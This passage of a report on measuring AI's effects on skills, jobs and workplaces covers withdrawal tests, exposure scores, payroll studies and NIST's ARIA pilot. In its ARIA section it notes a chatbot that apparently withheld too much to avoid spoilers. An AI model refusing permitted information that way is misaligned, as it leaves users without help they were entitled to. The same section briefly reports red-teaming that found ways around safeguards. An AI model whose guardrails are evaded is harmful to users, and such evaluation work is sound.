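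What users ask for seems to matter as much. In the repeated fractions trial, the 61 percent of the AI group who said they mainly got answers later solved 65 percent of the problems unaided. The 27 percent who said they mainly asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. In a supervised trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, summarised by Fan, access to an assistant *raised* unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

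None of these studies assigned people to ask for answers or explanations, so the difference could come from the kind of people who chose each. The fractions trial gives a reason to suspect this. Participants who had the assistant but ignored it solved 89 percent of the final problems, compared with 77 percent in the control group, which had no assistant. Neither group got help, so the people who ignored the assistant were probably more able or more determined, even though their pretest scores weren't significantly different.

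An evaluator can get around this by randomly encouraging some users to ask for explanations. If *y* is the average unaided score and *q* the share who mostly ask for explanations, then

effect of asking for explanations = (*y* encouraged − *y* others) ÷ (*q* encouraged − *q* others).

If encouragement raises that share from 30 to 60 percent and the average score by 3 points, the estimated effect is 3 ÷ 0.3 = 10 points for the people who changed how they asked. This assumes that encouragement affects scores only by changing what people ask. Researchers can also change the price of help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) randomly varied what it cost participants to consult an AI on logic puzzles.

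Experience has a less consistent effect. Beginners gained the most in customer service and in the Norwegian clinics while the AI was on, but they also have the most practice to lose. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Users who seemed to rely more on AI, judging by their practice records, improved more slowly, except for those on the rosters of elite competitions. The strongest programmers may use AI to supplement practice while others use it as a replacement. Or the elite contests, which forbid AI, may select people who learned well.

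### When losing a skill is a harm

People have handed skills to machines before, usually without regret. In *The skill was in the tool, not the person*, Neely (2026) calls this history the strongest argument against worrying, since calculators did not destroy numeracy and spreadsheets did not destroy financial judgement. Earlier tools did erode some abilities, and Lenharo mentions that satellite navigation has weakened people's sense of direction. But most drivers seem happy with that trade, and if they made it knowingly, it isn't an internality.

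Neely replies that a calculator carries out a skill its user already has, while generative AI performs the skill for the user. That distinction doesn't always hold, because a calculator will also do long division for a child who never learned it. A better test is whether other abilities depend on the skill. Liu and colleagues make this argument about fractions, which calculators can handle but students need to understand before they can learn algebra. A student who skips fractions is also unprepared for algebra, and at fifteen she is unlikely to realize this.

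The comparison with calculators also depends on reliability. People don't check a calculator's multiplication, but the chatbot in the Turkish school was wrong about half the time. Models in 2026 rarely fail at school mathematics, so the comparison is now stronger for that subject than for work where models still make mistakes that only an expert would notice, such as a flaw in the design of a large program. If users can no longer find those mistakes, whoever relies on the result is harmed.

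A withdrawal test doesn't directly measure how well people check AI output, because they do that while using the AI. An evaluator should add a test in which participants review AI output containing planted errors, and record how many errors they catch and how many correct passages they wrongly flag. Tsipursky describes an experiment with 758 knowledge workers that shows why checking is a separate ability. On a problem chosen to be beyond the AI's competence, those who used the AI were 19 percent less likely to reach the right answer. They hadn't had time to lose any skill, but they trusted the AI when they shouldn't have.

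Outages harm other people in a similar way. Bastani and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that pilots limit their use of autopilot so they could still fly safely when it failed. An airline has strong reasons to avoid a crash, but many firms bear only a small part of the damage when they can't work.

Suppose it costs a software firm $5,000 a year to keep one programmer in practice at repairing a hospital's booking system by hand. Each year there is a 2 percent chance that the system fails while the AI is down. If she were out of practice, that failure would cost the firm $100,000 and the hospital and its patients $400,000. Keeping her in practice saves the firm an average of 0.02 × $100,000 = $2,000 a year, so the firm won't pay $5,000 for it. But the average saving for the firm, the hospital and its patients together is 0.02 × $500,000 = $10,000 a year,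 twice what the practice costs. The loss of skill is therefore an externality in the strict sense, even if the programmer is happy to lose the skill.

The same example shows that not everyone has to keep every skill. One or two people who stay in practice may be enough, so the evaluator should test whether a team or profession can still do the work, as well as how its average member scores. If nobody keeps the skill, it is hard to rebuild, particularly if firms also hire fewer of the juniors who would have learned it.

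### Testing over months and years

Very little of this evidence covers a period long enough for skills to atrophy. The trials of developers, consultants and online volunteers lasted hours at most, and the researchers tested people straight afterwards. In the experiments on unaided ability that Fan reviews, the longest delay mentioned before a test is 45 days. In that trial, 120 students studied with or without a chatbot, and the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found that the length of use made no significant difference to results, but it could compare only the durations that existing studies covered.

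Repeated AI use might affect skill differently from a single session. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which people judged claims with AI help over several weeks. Their unaided accuracy at the start of each session did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new claims immediately after using the AI declined over that period.

The Codeforces records cover eight years and the Norwegian trial covers several years, but neither has a randomised comparison group. Lenharo reports on a longer case, in which accountants had spent more than a decade using an automated system that did not involve AI. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is plausible evidence that skills fade when a machine does the work for years, but it doesn't show how quickly they fade or how soon the accountants could have relearned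 them.

An employer could learn more by scheduling outages as an experiment. Each quarter, it would randomly choose a few teams to work without the assistant for a week and compare them with teams that had practised unaided every month. Results from the first day would mostly reflect disruption. A team whose work returned to its old standard by the end of the week was rusty, while one whose work was still poor had probably lost the skill. Workers may put off the hardest jobs until the assistant returns, so the employer should give every team the same test tasks.

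Students and freelancers have no employer to run such a test, so Fan proposes asking users for consent to link their chat records to independent tests of what they can do without AI. The study would randomly vary whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or an assessment of the user's own attempt. In one set of 574,740 student conversations with Claude, about 47 percent consisted of a request and an answer with little further engagement, but chat records alone don't show which of those students could have done the work themselves.

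## How to measure job displacement

A bookkeeper may lose her job because her employer finds AI cheaper, even if a withdrawal test shows that she still does the job well without AI. Displacement includes such losses and the jobs that employers never offer because AI does the work. Before measuring it, an evaluator has to decide what to count, because the wages that workers lose are often savings for someone else.

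### When lost wages are a cost to society

Suppose a firm pays a bookkeeper $50,000 a year and replaces her with an AI system that costs $20,000. The firm saves $30,000. If the best job she can find pays $35,000, she loses $15,000, so the two of them together are $15,000 better off. Let *w* be her old wage, *c* the cost of the AI system and *v* her new earnings. The combined change is

(*w* − *c*) − (*w* − *v*) = *v* − *c*.

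When a firm replaces a worker with AI, the wage she loses equals the wage the firm saves, so the two cancel out when gains and losses are added up. Economics textbooks therefore class lost wages as a pecuniary externality rather than an inefficiency. Her loss is real, and a government may want to compensate her, but blocking the replacement would cost the firm more than it saved her.

That conclusion depends on her finding other work. If she is unemployed all year, *v* is 0 and the two are $20,000 worse off, not counting the value of her free time to her. Real job searches take time, whereas in a frictionless labour market she would move straight to another job or offer to work for less. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find a job, and that those aged 35 and over are worst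 affected.

Faivre and Cen (2026) write in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that labour substitution is "not itself an externality" on a macroscale, but that its widespread effects may impose further costs on other people.

One reason is incomplete insurance. The bookkeeper can insure her house against fire, but she can't buy a policy that pays out if AI makes her occupation obsolete. She may lose that house if she loses $15,000, while a gain of $30,000 spread over thousands of shareholders makes little difference to any of them. Faivre and Cen add that AI can devalue the same skill in many occupations at once, which makes it harder to switch occupations. This would also make insurance against obsolescence hard to sell, since many customers would claim at the same time.

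Job displacement also costs the government money. If the bookkeeper paid $10,000 in tax on her wage and now receives $12,000 in benefits, she is $28,000 worse off and the public budget is $22,000 worse off. The firm had no reason to consider either loss. A 20 percent tax on its extra profit would recover only $6,000 of the public loss.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) analyses the demand that firms lose when displaced workers spend less. In an example invented here to illustrate the argument, ten firms sell to one another's workers, and each can save $30,000 by automating a job. Each displaced worker then spends less, which reduces the ten firms' combined profit by $35,000. The firm that automates bears only a tenth of that loss, $3,500, so it gains by automating. But when all ten automate a job, each saves $30,000 and loses $35,000. Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that bargaining,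 retraining, universal basic income and taxes on capital income can't solve this problem, and that only a Pigouvian tax on automation can.

The argument applies if AI displaces people faster than the economy can reabsorb them. Much of the lost demand may return if owners and customers spend what they save, or if a central bank cuts interest rates when spending weakens.

The last harm is lost training. Employers who stop hiring juniors save on wages now, but they also stop producing the experienced workers that firms across the industry will later want. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes producing work, such as writing code, from judging whether it is correct, and argues that people acquire much of their judgement by producing work and running into errors. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that AI's plausible output can hide the loss of such skills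 until something breaks. The paper is a conceptual synthesis without new data, so it can't show how fast or how large the loss is.

An economist could accept all of this and still object to taxing displacement, because each of these costs has a narrower remedy, such as wage insurance or subsidised apprenticeships, that wouldn't discourage useful automation. A tax would also penalise a firm even if the bookkeeper it displaced found a better job the following week. But few countries offer these remedies on the scale that rapid displacement would require, and until they do, other people bear the costs.

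An evaluator can avoid settling that dispute by reporting lost wages separately from time out of work, later earnings, changes in taxes and benefits, and entry-level hiring. Readers can then apply either definition, for instance when considering whether lost wages should count towards OpenAI's dollar threshold for severe harm.

### Testing models on paid work

The most direct evidence about capability comes from giving models work that people are paid to do. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, compares models' work with that of industry professionals on a fixed set of economically valuable tasks. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that AI systems matched or beat the professionals nearly half the time in 2025. The Remote Labor Index uses real remote-work projects. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agents completed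 only 2.5 percent of these projects acceptably when the index came out in 2025.

Both scores are too old to describe current models, but the difference between them is still informative. The two teams tested AI systems in the same year and got results almost 20 times apart. One likely reason is that a benchmark designer has already defined the task and the materials it needs, whereas a client's project includes working those out. A claim that AI can do some percentage of a job therefore means little without a description of the work the testers chose.

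Even a perfect score wouldn't show how many jobs will disappear. Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for each set of accounts by a share *s*, and the lower price leads customers to order a share *g* more of them. Employment becomes

(1 − *s*) × (1 + *g*)

times its old level. If *s* is 40 percent and *g* is 25 percent, employment falls to 0.6 × 1.25 = 75 percent. If orders rise by 67 percent, nobody loses a job overall. A benchmark gives some idea of how large *s* could be, but *g* depends on customers. Even *s* depends on whether firms adopt the system and how much checking its work needs.

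### Building an exposure score

Exposure scores cover far more occupations than any benchmark of finished work. In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues produced the most widely used set in a project led from OpenAI. They started with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation involves. Human raters and GPT-4 then judged whether a tool based on a language model would at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality.

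The usual version, called β, gives a task a full point if the language model alone would save that much time, and half a point if the saving would also require additional software. If a bookkeeper has ten equally weighted tasks, of which four need only the model, four need extra software and two are unexposed, then

β = (4 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) ÷ 10 = 0.6.

Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80 percent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to language models, and that 19 percent had at least half exposed. These figures measure exposure, but people often misread them as forecasts of job loss. A tool that halves the time a task takes could make a bookkeeper redundant or let her take on twice as many clients, and her exposure score would be the same in both cases.

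Lund and colleagues, at Cohere's research lab, list several other problems. The scores describe GPT-4 in early 2023, and they treat a job as a list of separate tasks, which leaves out tacit knowledge and relationships. O*NET describes American workplaces and has no separate category for data workers, so a study based on these scores may not detect job losses if AI takes over labelling.

Exposure scores also depend on which model does the rating. Lund and colleagues describe a study in which Yin and co-authors applied the 2023 rubric with three newer models and found a 3.6-fold spread in average exposure. Most employment studies use only the ranking of occupations, which would stay the same if one model scored every job 3.6 times as high as another did. But the models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work, so the rankings of those occupations could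 easily differ between models.

Combining several scores helps explain why unemployment risk differs between occupations. Frank and colleagues, also summarised by Lund and colleagues, found that individual scores correlated only weakly with one another, and some correlated negatively. A weighted combination of five scores explained 29.8 percent of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations, much more than single scores did.

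### What people use AI for

Usage data record what people do, rather than relying on a rater's guess. For its Economic Index, Anthropic matches conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks and has Claude classify them as automation, in which AI substitutes for the person's work, or augmentation, in which it complements that work. *Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites an augmentation share of 52 percent in a recent edition of the Index, up from 47 percent in 2025. Anthropic's 2026 labour-market study, by Massenkoff and McCrory, uses both usage data and the older exposure scores.

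The Index covers only one company's products. The first release that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used included only the consumer app, and later ones added software that calls Claude directly. Transcripts also don't show what the employer decides. If a clerk has Claude write a report, the conversation counts as automation whether she spends the saved hour on other work or loses her job a month later.

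Surveys can detect changes in work that a count of jobs would miss, such as how workers use the time chatbots save them and whether they take on new tasks. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2024, and 85 percent of chatbot users said they put the time they saved into other tasks. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17 percent of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with 8 percent elsewhere.

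Government surveys measure how widely firms use AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Census Bureau figure that 25 percent of US workplaces use AI. The Bureau widened its question in November 2025 to cover AI in any business function, so part of the apparent growth since earlier surveys comes from the new wording.

### Comparing exposed jobs with other jobs

Benchmarks, scores and usage data can suggest where displacement might happen. To detect it, researchers need records of who has a job, and something to compare them with. The usual method, difference-in-differences, is the same calculation as in the withdrawal test, except that nobody has assigned the groups at random. These invented numbers show employment among young workers before and after firms adopt AI:

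| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-exposed jobs | 100 | 88 | −12 |
| Other jobs | 100 | 97 | −3 |

The estimate is

(88 − 100) − (97 − 100) = −12 − (−3) = −9.

The second group is used to estimate what would have happened to the first without AI. If a weak economy eliminated 3 jobs in every occupation, AI accounts for the other 9 lost in the first group. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, which economists call the parallel-trends assumption.

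This comparison would misstate AI's effect if the two groups of jobs were already diverging. Suppose exposed jobs had been shrinking by 2 a year relative to other jobs, and the table covers three years. The old trend accounts for −6 of the −9 difference, which leaves −3 for AI. Researchers can check for an earlier trend by plotting the gap between the two groups for several years before AI arrived.

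A rise in interest rates causes a different problem because it comes at about the same time as the AI. US rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If exposed jobs are mostly at firms that depend on borrowing, higher rates might reduce those jobs by 5 more than other jobs, and correcting for this would shrink the estimate for AI from −9 to −4. Correcting for the old trend as well would give −9 + 6 + 5 = +2, so AI would seem to have created jobs.

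Older workers can serve as an extra check. If older workers' employment in exposed jobs fell by 4 relative to their employment in other jobs, and AI hardly affects older workers, then something else probably caused the drop. Subtracting that change from the young workers' −9 leaves −5. This correction fails if a shock other than AI mainly hits the young, as in a general hiring freeze, when people who already have jobs keep them but new graduates can't get hired.

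Workers who change occupation also distort the result. If 2 of the people displaced from exposed jobs took jobs in the second group, that group would have ended at 95 without them. The estimate should then be −12 − (−5) = −7, because the original calculation counted those people twice, as a loss in one group and a gain in the other.

None of these corrections would isolate the effect of a single model. Several developers released dozens of models between the "before" and "after" periods, and firms switched between them. A bookkeeper's exposure score is also the same whichever model her employer buys. To measure one model's effect, researchers would need some firms to get it earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans, such as a lottery for early access. A developer that cited national employment figures in a system card as evidence about its own model would mislead readers,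 whether the figures were good or bad.

### Young workers in American payrolls

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have the most detailed recent data. They analysed payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for many US employers, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

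The study found no sign of widespread job loss. Employment grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap by the same measure was 15 percent.

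The gap arose because employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because those already in them became more likely to leave or lose them. Base pay has hardly changed, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which are an important part of pay in many of these occupations.

The type of AI use also matters. When the team analyzed automation, augmentation and overall usage from Anthropic's Index together, one standard deviation more automation was associated with about 10 percent lower employment growth for the youngest workers. Augmentation had no clear relationship with their employment and a small positive one for workers over 40. This pattern is some of the better evidence that AI is involved, because a rise in interest rates wouldn't obviously produce it.

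The team also added controls to test other explanations. The table shows the percentage-point change in young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth relative to the least exposed fifth, for firms with records going back to 2018. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Controls | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
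| Working from home | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Controlling for interest rates barely changes the estimate, though the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. Controlling for education halves the estimate, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues give two possible explanations. Graduates may have done worse for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case the smaller estimate is better. Or AI may replace the kind of knowledge that degrees certify, in which case the control removes part of the effect they want to measure. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates, so the data can't cleanly separate the two explanations.

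Exposed jobs gained about 13 points relative to other jobs in the first months of the pandemic and have lost about 30 since. Roughly the first 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic gain, returning the gap to its old level by late 2022. Exposed jobs then kept declining relative to the others, which a return to the old level alone wouldn't explain.

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was −13.2 points in the ADP data but only −2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a national survey, with an interval from −5.5 to +1.1. ADP's clients are larger than average, and the main sample includes only firms that existed throughout, so it leaves out new companies. The 19 percent figure may well be too high for the country as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators rather than causal estimates.

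### Evidence from Denmark and from recent graduates

Humlum and Vestergaard used surveys, rather than exposure scores, to identify which Danish workers and workplaces had adopted chatbots. They linked the surveys to government records of pay and hours up to December 2024, and compared adopters with similar workers and workplaces that hadn't adopted chatbots. The differences in earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent.

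They also found that employment had fallen among young people in exposed occupations, as it had in America. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut young workers any more than other workplaces had. If chatbots were causing the decline, we would expect it mainly where people were using them.

This evidence is not decisive. About 40 percent of workers had used chatbots even where their employer did nothing to promote them, and active promotion almost doubled that share. Comparing the two kinds of workplace would therefore reveal less than half of any effect of use, according to the dilution formula for trials in which the control group also uses AI. An accountancy firm with AI might also take customers from one without it, so that jobs disappear at the firm that never adopted AI. The records stop before the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, which can do much more of a job than the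 chatbots of 2024.

American résumé data suggest the opposite. *Execution and Evaluation* cites a study of firms that had advertised for specialists to integrate generative AI. Junior employment at these firms fell by about 9 percent relative to other firms within six quarters of early 2023. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that job adverts are a good measure of who uses chatbots, since a firm can buy a subscription without hiring a specialist. Firms that advertise such posts may also have been changing their hiring for other reasons.

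Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at US unemployment in June, July and August 2026. Recent graduates' unemployment had not jumped compared with earlier summers, or risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly 2 percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase for 2026.

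Job displacement can show up in payroll data but not in the unemployment rate. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now manages a shop isn't counted as unemployed, but she is missing from the occupations exposed to AI. In the ADP data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9 percent, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline in more exposed ones. To measure her loss, researchers would have to follow her earnings for years.

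New jobs are particularly hard to count because many appear in companies that didn't exist when a study began. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) tracks jobs at newly opened establishments. In the industries it classifies as compatible with AI, openings since late 2022 added extra jobs equal to 5.69 percent of 2019 employment. The standard error was 5.72, so the true figure could be zero or twice the estimate.

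Together, these studies make it likely that hiring of young people for jobs exposed to AI slowed, and unlikely that there was general job loss up to mid-2026. AI is a plausible cause of the slowdown, but the Danish result and the education control are both consistent with other causes.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

News reports often use a simpler measure, the reasons companies give when they announce layoffs. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Goldman's own model gave a larger figure in June, a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects.

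Monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI vary widely. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counted 38,579 such announced cuts in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese financial news report, for the November figure. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives the November total for all causes as 75,321, so AI accounted for 28 percent. AI's ability to replace people didn't change enough between October and November to explain the increase, so these figures mostly reflect when a few large employers made announcements.

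The number of job cuts attributed to AI can be too high. A company that over-hired or lost customers may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026) calls the evidence for such claims "patchy". Companies may also cut staff to pay for AI rather than because AI can do the work. Andy Challenger said in April that AI was replacing the money for those roles, whether or not it was replacing the jobs. Some announced cuts also never happen.

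Counts of AI layoffs can be too low because they include only layoffs that a company announces and attributes to AI. They omit jobs that managers decide not to advertise and teams that shrink as people retire. This omission is serious because the payroll data suggest that reduced hiring is the main way AI affects young workers. Laws that require employers to report layoffs would miss the same losses unless they also covered hiring.

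The timing of layoffs can also hide AI's role. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that firms have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. In the next recession, an employer might lay off clerks whose work AI had already been doing for two years, and blame the economy. A before-and-after comparison would overstate AI's role if it attributed all of the recession's layoffs to AI.

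Surveying workers gives a much higher total. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, in which about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. Three percent of the roughly 160 million employed Americans would be almost 5 million people, more than 20 times Goldman's count. But from sampling error alone, the share could be from about 2 to 4 percent, and people who lose a job often don't know the real reason. In the same survey, about 9 percent credited AI with a promotion.

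Goldman also estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than the normal trend would predict. It would be a mistake to subtract this figure from the layoff figure, or the reverse, because the construction figure is an estimate relative to a trend and the layoff figure is a count of announcements. The construction jobs also end when the data centre opens, and few of the people laid off from jobs such as graphic design will probably have moved into trades such as electrical work.

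### Do benchmarks steer development towards replacing people?

Benchmarks can help anticipate displacement, but they might also contribute to it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that most benchmarks compare an AI working alone with a person working alone, and that researchers treat a problem as solved when the AI does better. Researchers work to improve the scores that bring recognition, so they build systems that substitute for people. They give little attention to abilities that matter in a partner, such as asking good questions or admitting uncertainty, because hardly any benchmarks measure them.

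Kulveit and colleagues propose testing people and AI together. Their suggested first experiment would have programmers fix real bugs in open-source software. It would compare people alone, AI alone, people working with AI in real time, and people and AI taking turns. The researchers would record how many bugs each arrangement fixed, how often people were right to overrule the AI, and how well people did unaided before and afterwards. The last measure would make the experiment partly a withdrawal test. They would keep tests of AI alone as a cheap first screen and save studies with participants mainly for systems close to release.

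They mostly answer practical objections, such as the cost of recruiting people and the difficulty of reproducing results when people differ. A more serious objection is that employers' incentives steer development more than benchmarks do. A firm that can save $30,000 by replacing its bookkeeper will pay for a system that does so, regardless of what benchmarks measure. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, competition similarly pushes firms to automate even when they know it will leave all of them worse off.

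Better teamwork between people and AI might not save jobs either. An assistant that lets one programmer do the work of two would score very well on a team benchmark. It would also halve the labour needed for each program, so employment would fall unless customers ordered twice as much software. If employment fell, the programmers who kept their jobs would get the benefit of working with the assistant.

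The evidence doesn't settle the case for team benchmarks. Payroll data support part of it, because young workers' employment fell where people used AI for automation and not where they used it for augmentation. But augmentation's share of Claude use rose between 2025 and 2026 while most benchmarks still tested AI alone, which suggests that users have considerable influence over how AI fits into their work. A developer could test the effect of team benchmarks more directly by tuning one version of a coding assistant for its solo score and another for its team score, giving each to randomly chosen firms, and comparing how many junior programmers the two groups hired over the next two years.

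## How to test AI systems in the settings where they are used

Some methods can detect only one kind of harm, such as withdrawal tests for lost skill or payroll records for lost jobs. But an AI assistant can affect a workplace in several ways at once, including some that nobody thought to look for. In a broader kind of evaluation, researchers give the system to people with a task to do, and record what happens to the people as well as what the system writes.

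### The ARIA pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried a version of this. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST tested them on three everyday tasks that stood in for more serious risks (NIST, 2025). In TV Spoilers, a chatbot had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, much as another system might have to protect private or dangerous information. Meal Planner stood in for the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias, and Pathfinder, a travel planner, stood in for the risk of confident false statements.

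The programme has three levels of testing:

- Model testing uses a fixed list of prompts. For Meal Planner, the script asked for July 4th hamburgers and hot dogs, then for versions that were vegetarian, cost under $50 or suited a nut allergy.
- In red-teaming, people try to break the application's guardrails, the rules about what it may tell users and what it must withhold. Making it withhold permitted information also counts as a success.
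- In field testing, people get an ordinary goal, such as planning a meal, and chat until they have what they need. They then fill in a questionnaire, which asks, for example, how likely they are to cook the meal.

Annotators labelled 508 dialogues from the pilot. NIST converted their labels and the testers' questionnaire answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where 10 is worst. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain how a "measurement tree" combines them. Answers to single questions are at the bottom, and each step up the tree summarises the scores below it, mostly by averaging. The last step takes the highest of the three levels:

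overall risk = max(model testing, red-teaming, field testing).

NIST published these results for three applications:

| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The rows describe different models doing different tasks, so they can't show which model is best. But each application got its worst score at a different level, so an evaluator who used only one level would have missed the worst score for two of the three applications.

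Meal Planner did badly on scripted prompts and fairly well with real users. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, that the model may handle one-off automated prompts poorly, or that the script may not resemble real use. NIST's detailed scores make the first explanation less likely. Annotators answered the same five questions about both kinds of dialogue and rated the scripted ones worse, with an average score of 6.30 against about 2.8 for the field tests. Users' failure to notice faults can't explain that gap, because both sets of scores came from annotators. The scripted scores came from small samples, though, so chance may explain part of the gap.

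The TV Spoilers result is more useful to a designer. The typical field tester strongly disagreed that the chatbot had revealed spoilers, but rated it only in the middle of the scale for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. The chatbot may have avoided spoilers by withholding too much, which a test that counted only leaked spoilers would have missed.

The pilot was small, with 19 field testers and 51 red-teamers giving their impressions. Its annotators considered whether a guardrail had failed in 741 cases, and couldn't tell in 111 of them (15 percent). Greenberg and colleagues advise against using the scores to rank models until NIST can calculate the scores' uncertainty. The field tests measured people's reactions to a conversation, so they could not detect any of the four harms.

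Since the pilot, NIST has focused on helping others run such tests. In March, NIST (2026) described ARIA as a source of resources for organisations evaluating their own systems, and in September it published a planning manual for them. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft whose comment period closed in October, offers a four-stage method for designing a custom assessment. ARIA doesn't certify products, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, so no application can pass or fail.

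The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a red-teaming exercise in the ARIA programme in October 2024 that found 139 new ways around safeguards. The results were never published, reportedly for political reasons.

### The case for studying second-order effects

Several people who helped design ARIA later argued for much longer field tests. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) distinguish first-order effects (a system's immediate outputs) from second-order effects (the longer-term results of people using it). A wrong answer from the coding assistant is a first-order effect, while second-order effects include a programmer no longer checking its answers and the fault that later reaches a customer.

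Schwartz and colleagues argue that second-order effects depend on how people interpret an output and act on it, which no benchmark captures. They want hundreds or thousands of participants to use AI systems in repeated sessions over days or weeks, with random assignment and records of what the participants do afterwards.

A good proxy metric would be cheaper than studies of people, but researchers need those studies to validate it. The simulated environment that Schwartz and colleagues propose for these tests is a more serious problem. Volunteers there have no manager counting their calls and no patients waiting, so they may check the AI's work more carefully than they would on the job.

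*Reality Check* is a position paper and reports no experiment. It proposes testing hubs, staffed by people from universities, industry and civil society, because no existing institution is dedicated to this work. It also concedes that feedback from thousands of people doesn't automatically reveal an effect on democracy or the workforce.

### CIRCLE, from a worry to a measurement

People outside AI development tend to describe their worries in terms too vague to measure. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, propose six stages for turning such worries into evidence, and illustrate them with a hypothetical school that is introducing a chatbot:

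1. Contextualize: evaluators ask school leaders, teachers and the community what they hope for and fear. One fear is that teachers and students will defer to the chatbot's judgement. The evaluators name this "over-reliance" and write a brief about it.
2. Identify: they decide what evidence would reveal over-reliance, and plan the scenarios, participants and comparison groups.
3. Represent: they run the trial with varied participants, including people who don't use AI, and can run automated tests alongside it.
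4. Compare: they connect the idea to behaviour they can count, such as how often a teacher reviews AI-written quizzes for the required learning outcomes. They then compare this with students' results and chatbot transcripts.
5. Learn: they discuss the findings with participants and write them up in plain language for the people who have to decide.
6. Extend: they monitor use and learning after the trial, and use what they find to revise the original questions.

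The fourth stage is where a worry is most likely to turn into the wrong number. Suppose a teacher reviews 80 percent of her AI-written quizzes in September and 30 percent in December. That looks like over-reliance. But suppose the chatbot also improved, so that 10 percent of its quizzes were faulty in September and only 4 percent in December. If she catches every fault in the quizzes she reviews, the number of faulty quizzes per 50 that reach students is

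September: 50 × 0.10 × (1 − 0.80) = 1.0

December: 50 × 0.04 × (1 − 0.30) = 1.4.

Her reviewing fell by more than half, but students are only slightly worse off, so the evaluators should measure both how often she reviews quizzes and how many faults get past her. They should also keep the original wording of the worry beside the metric, so that the people who raised it can say whether the metric still measures it.

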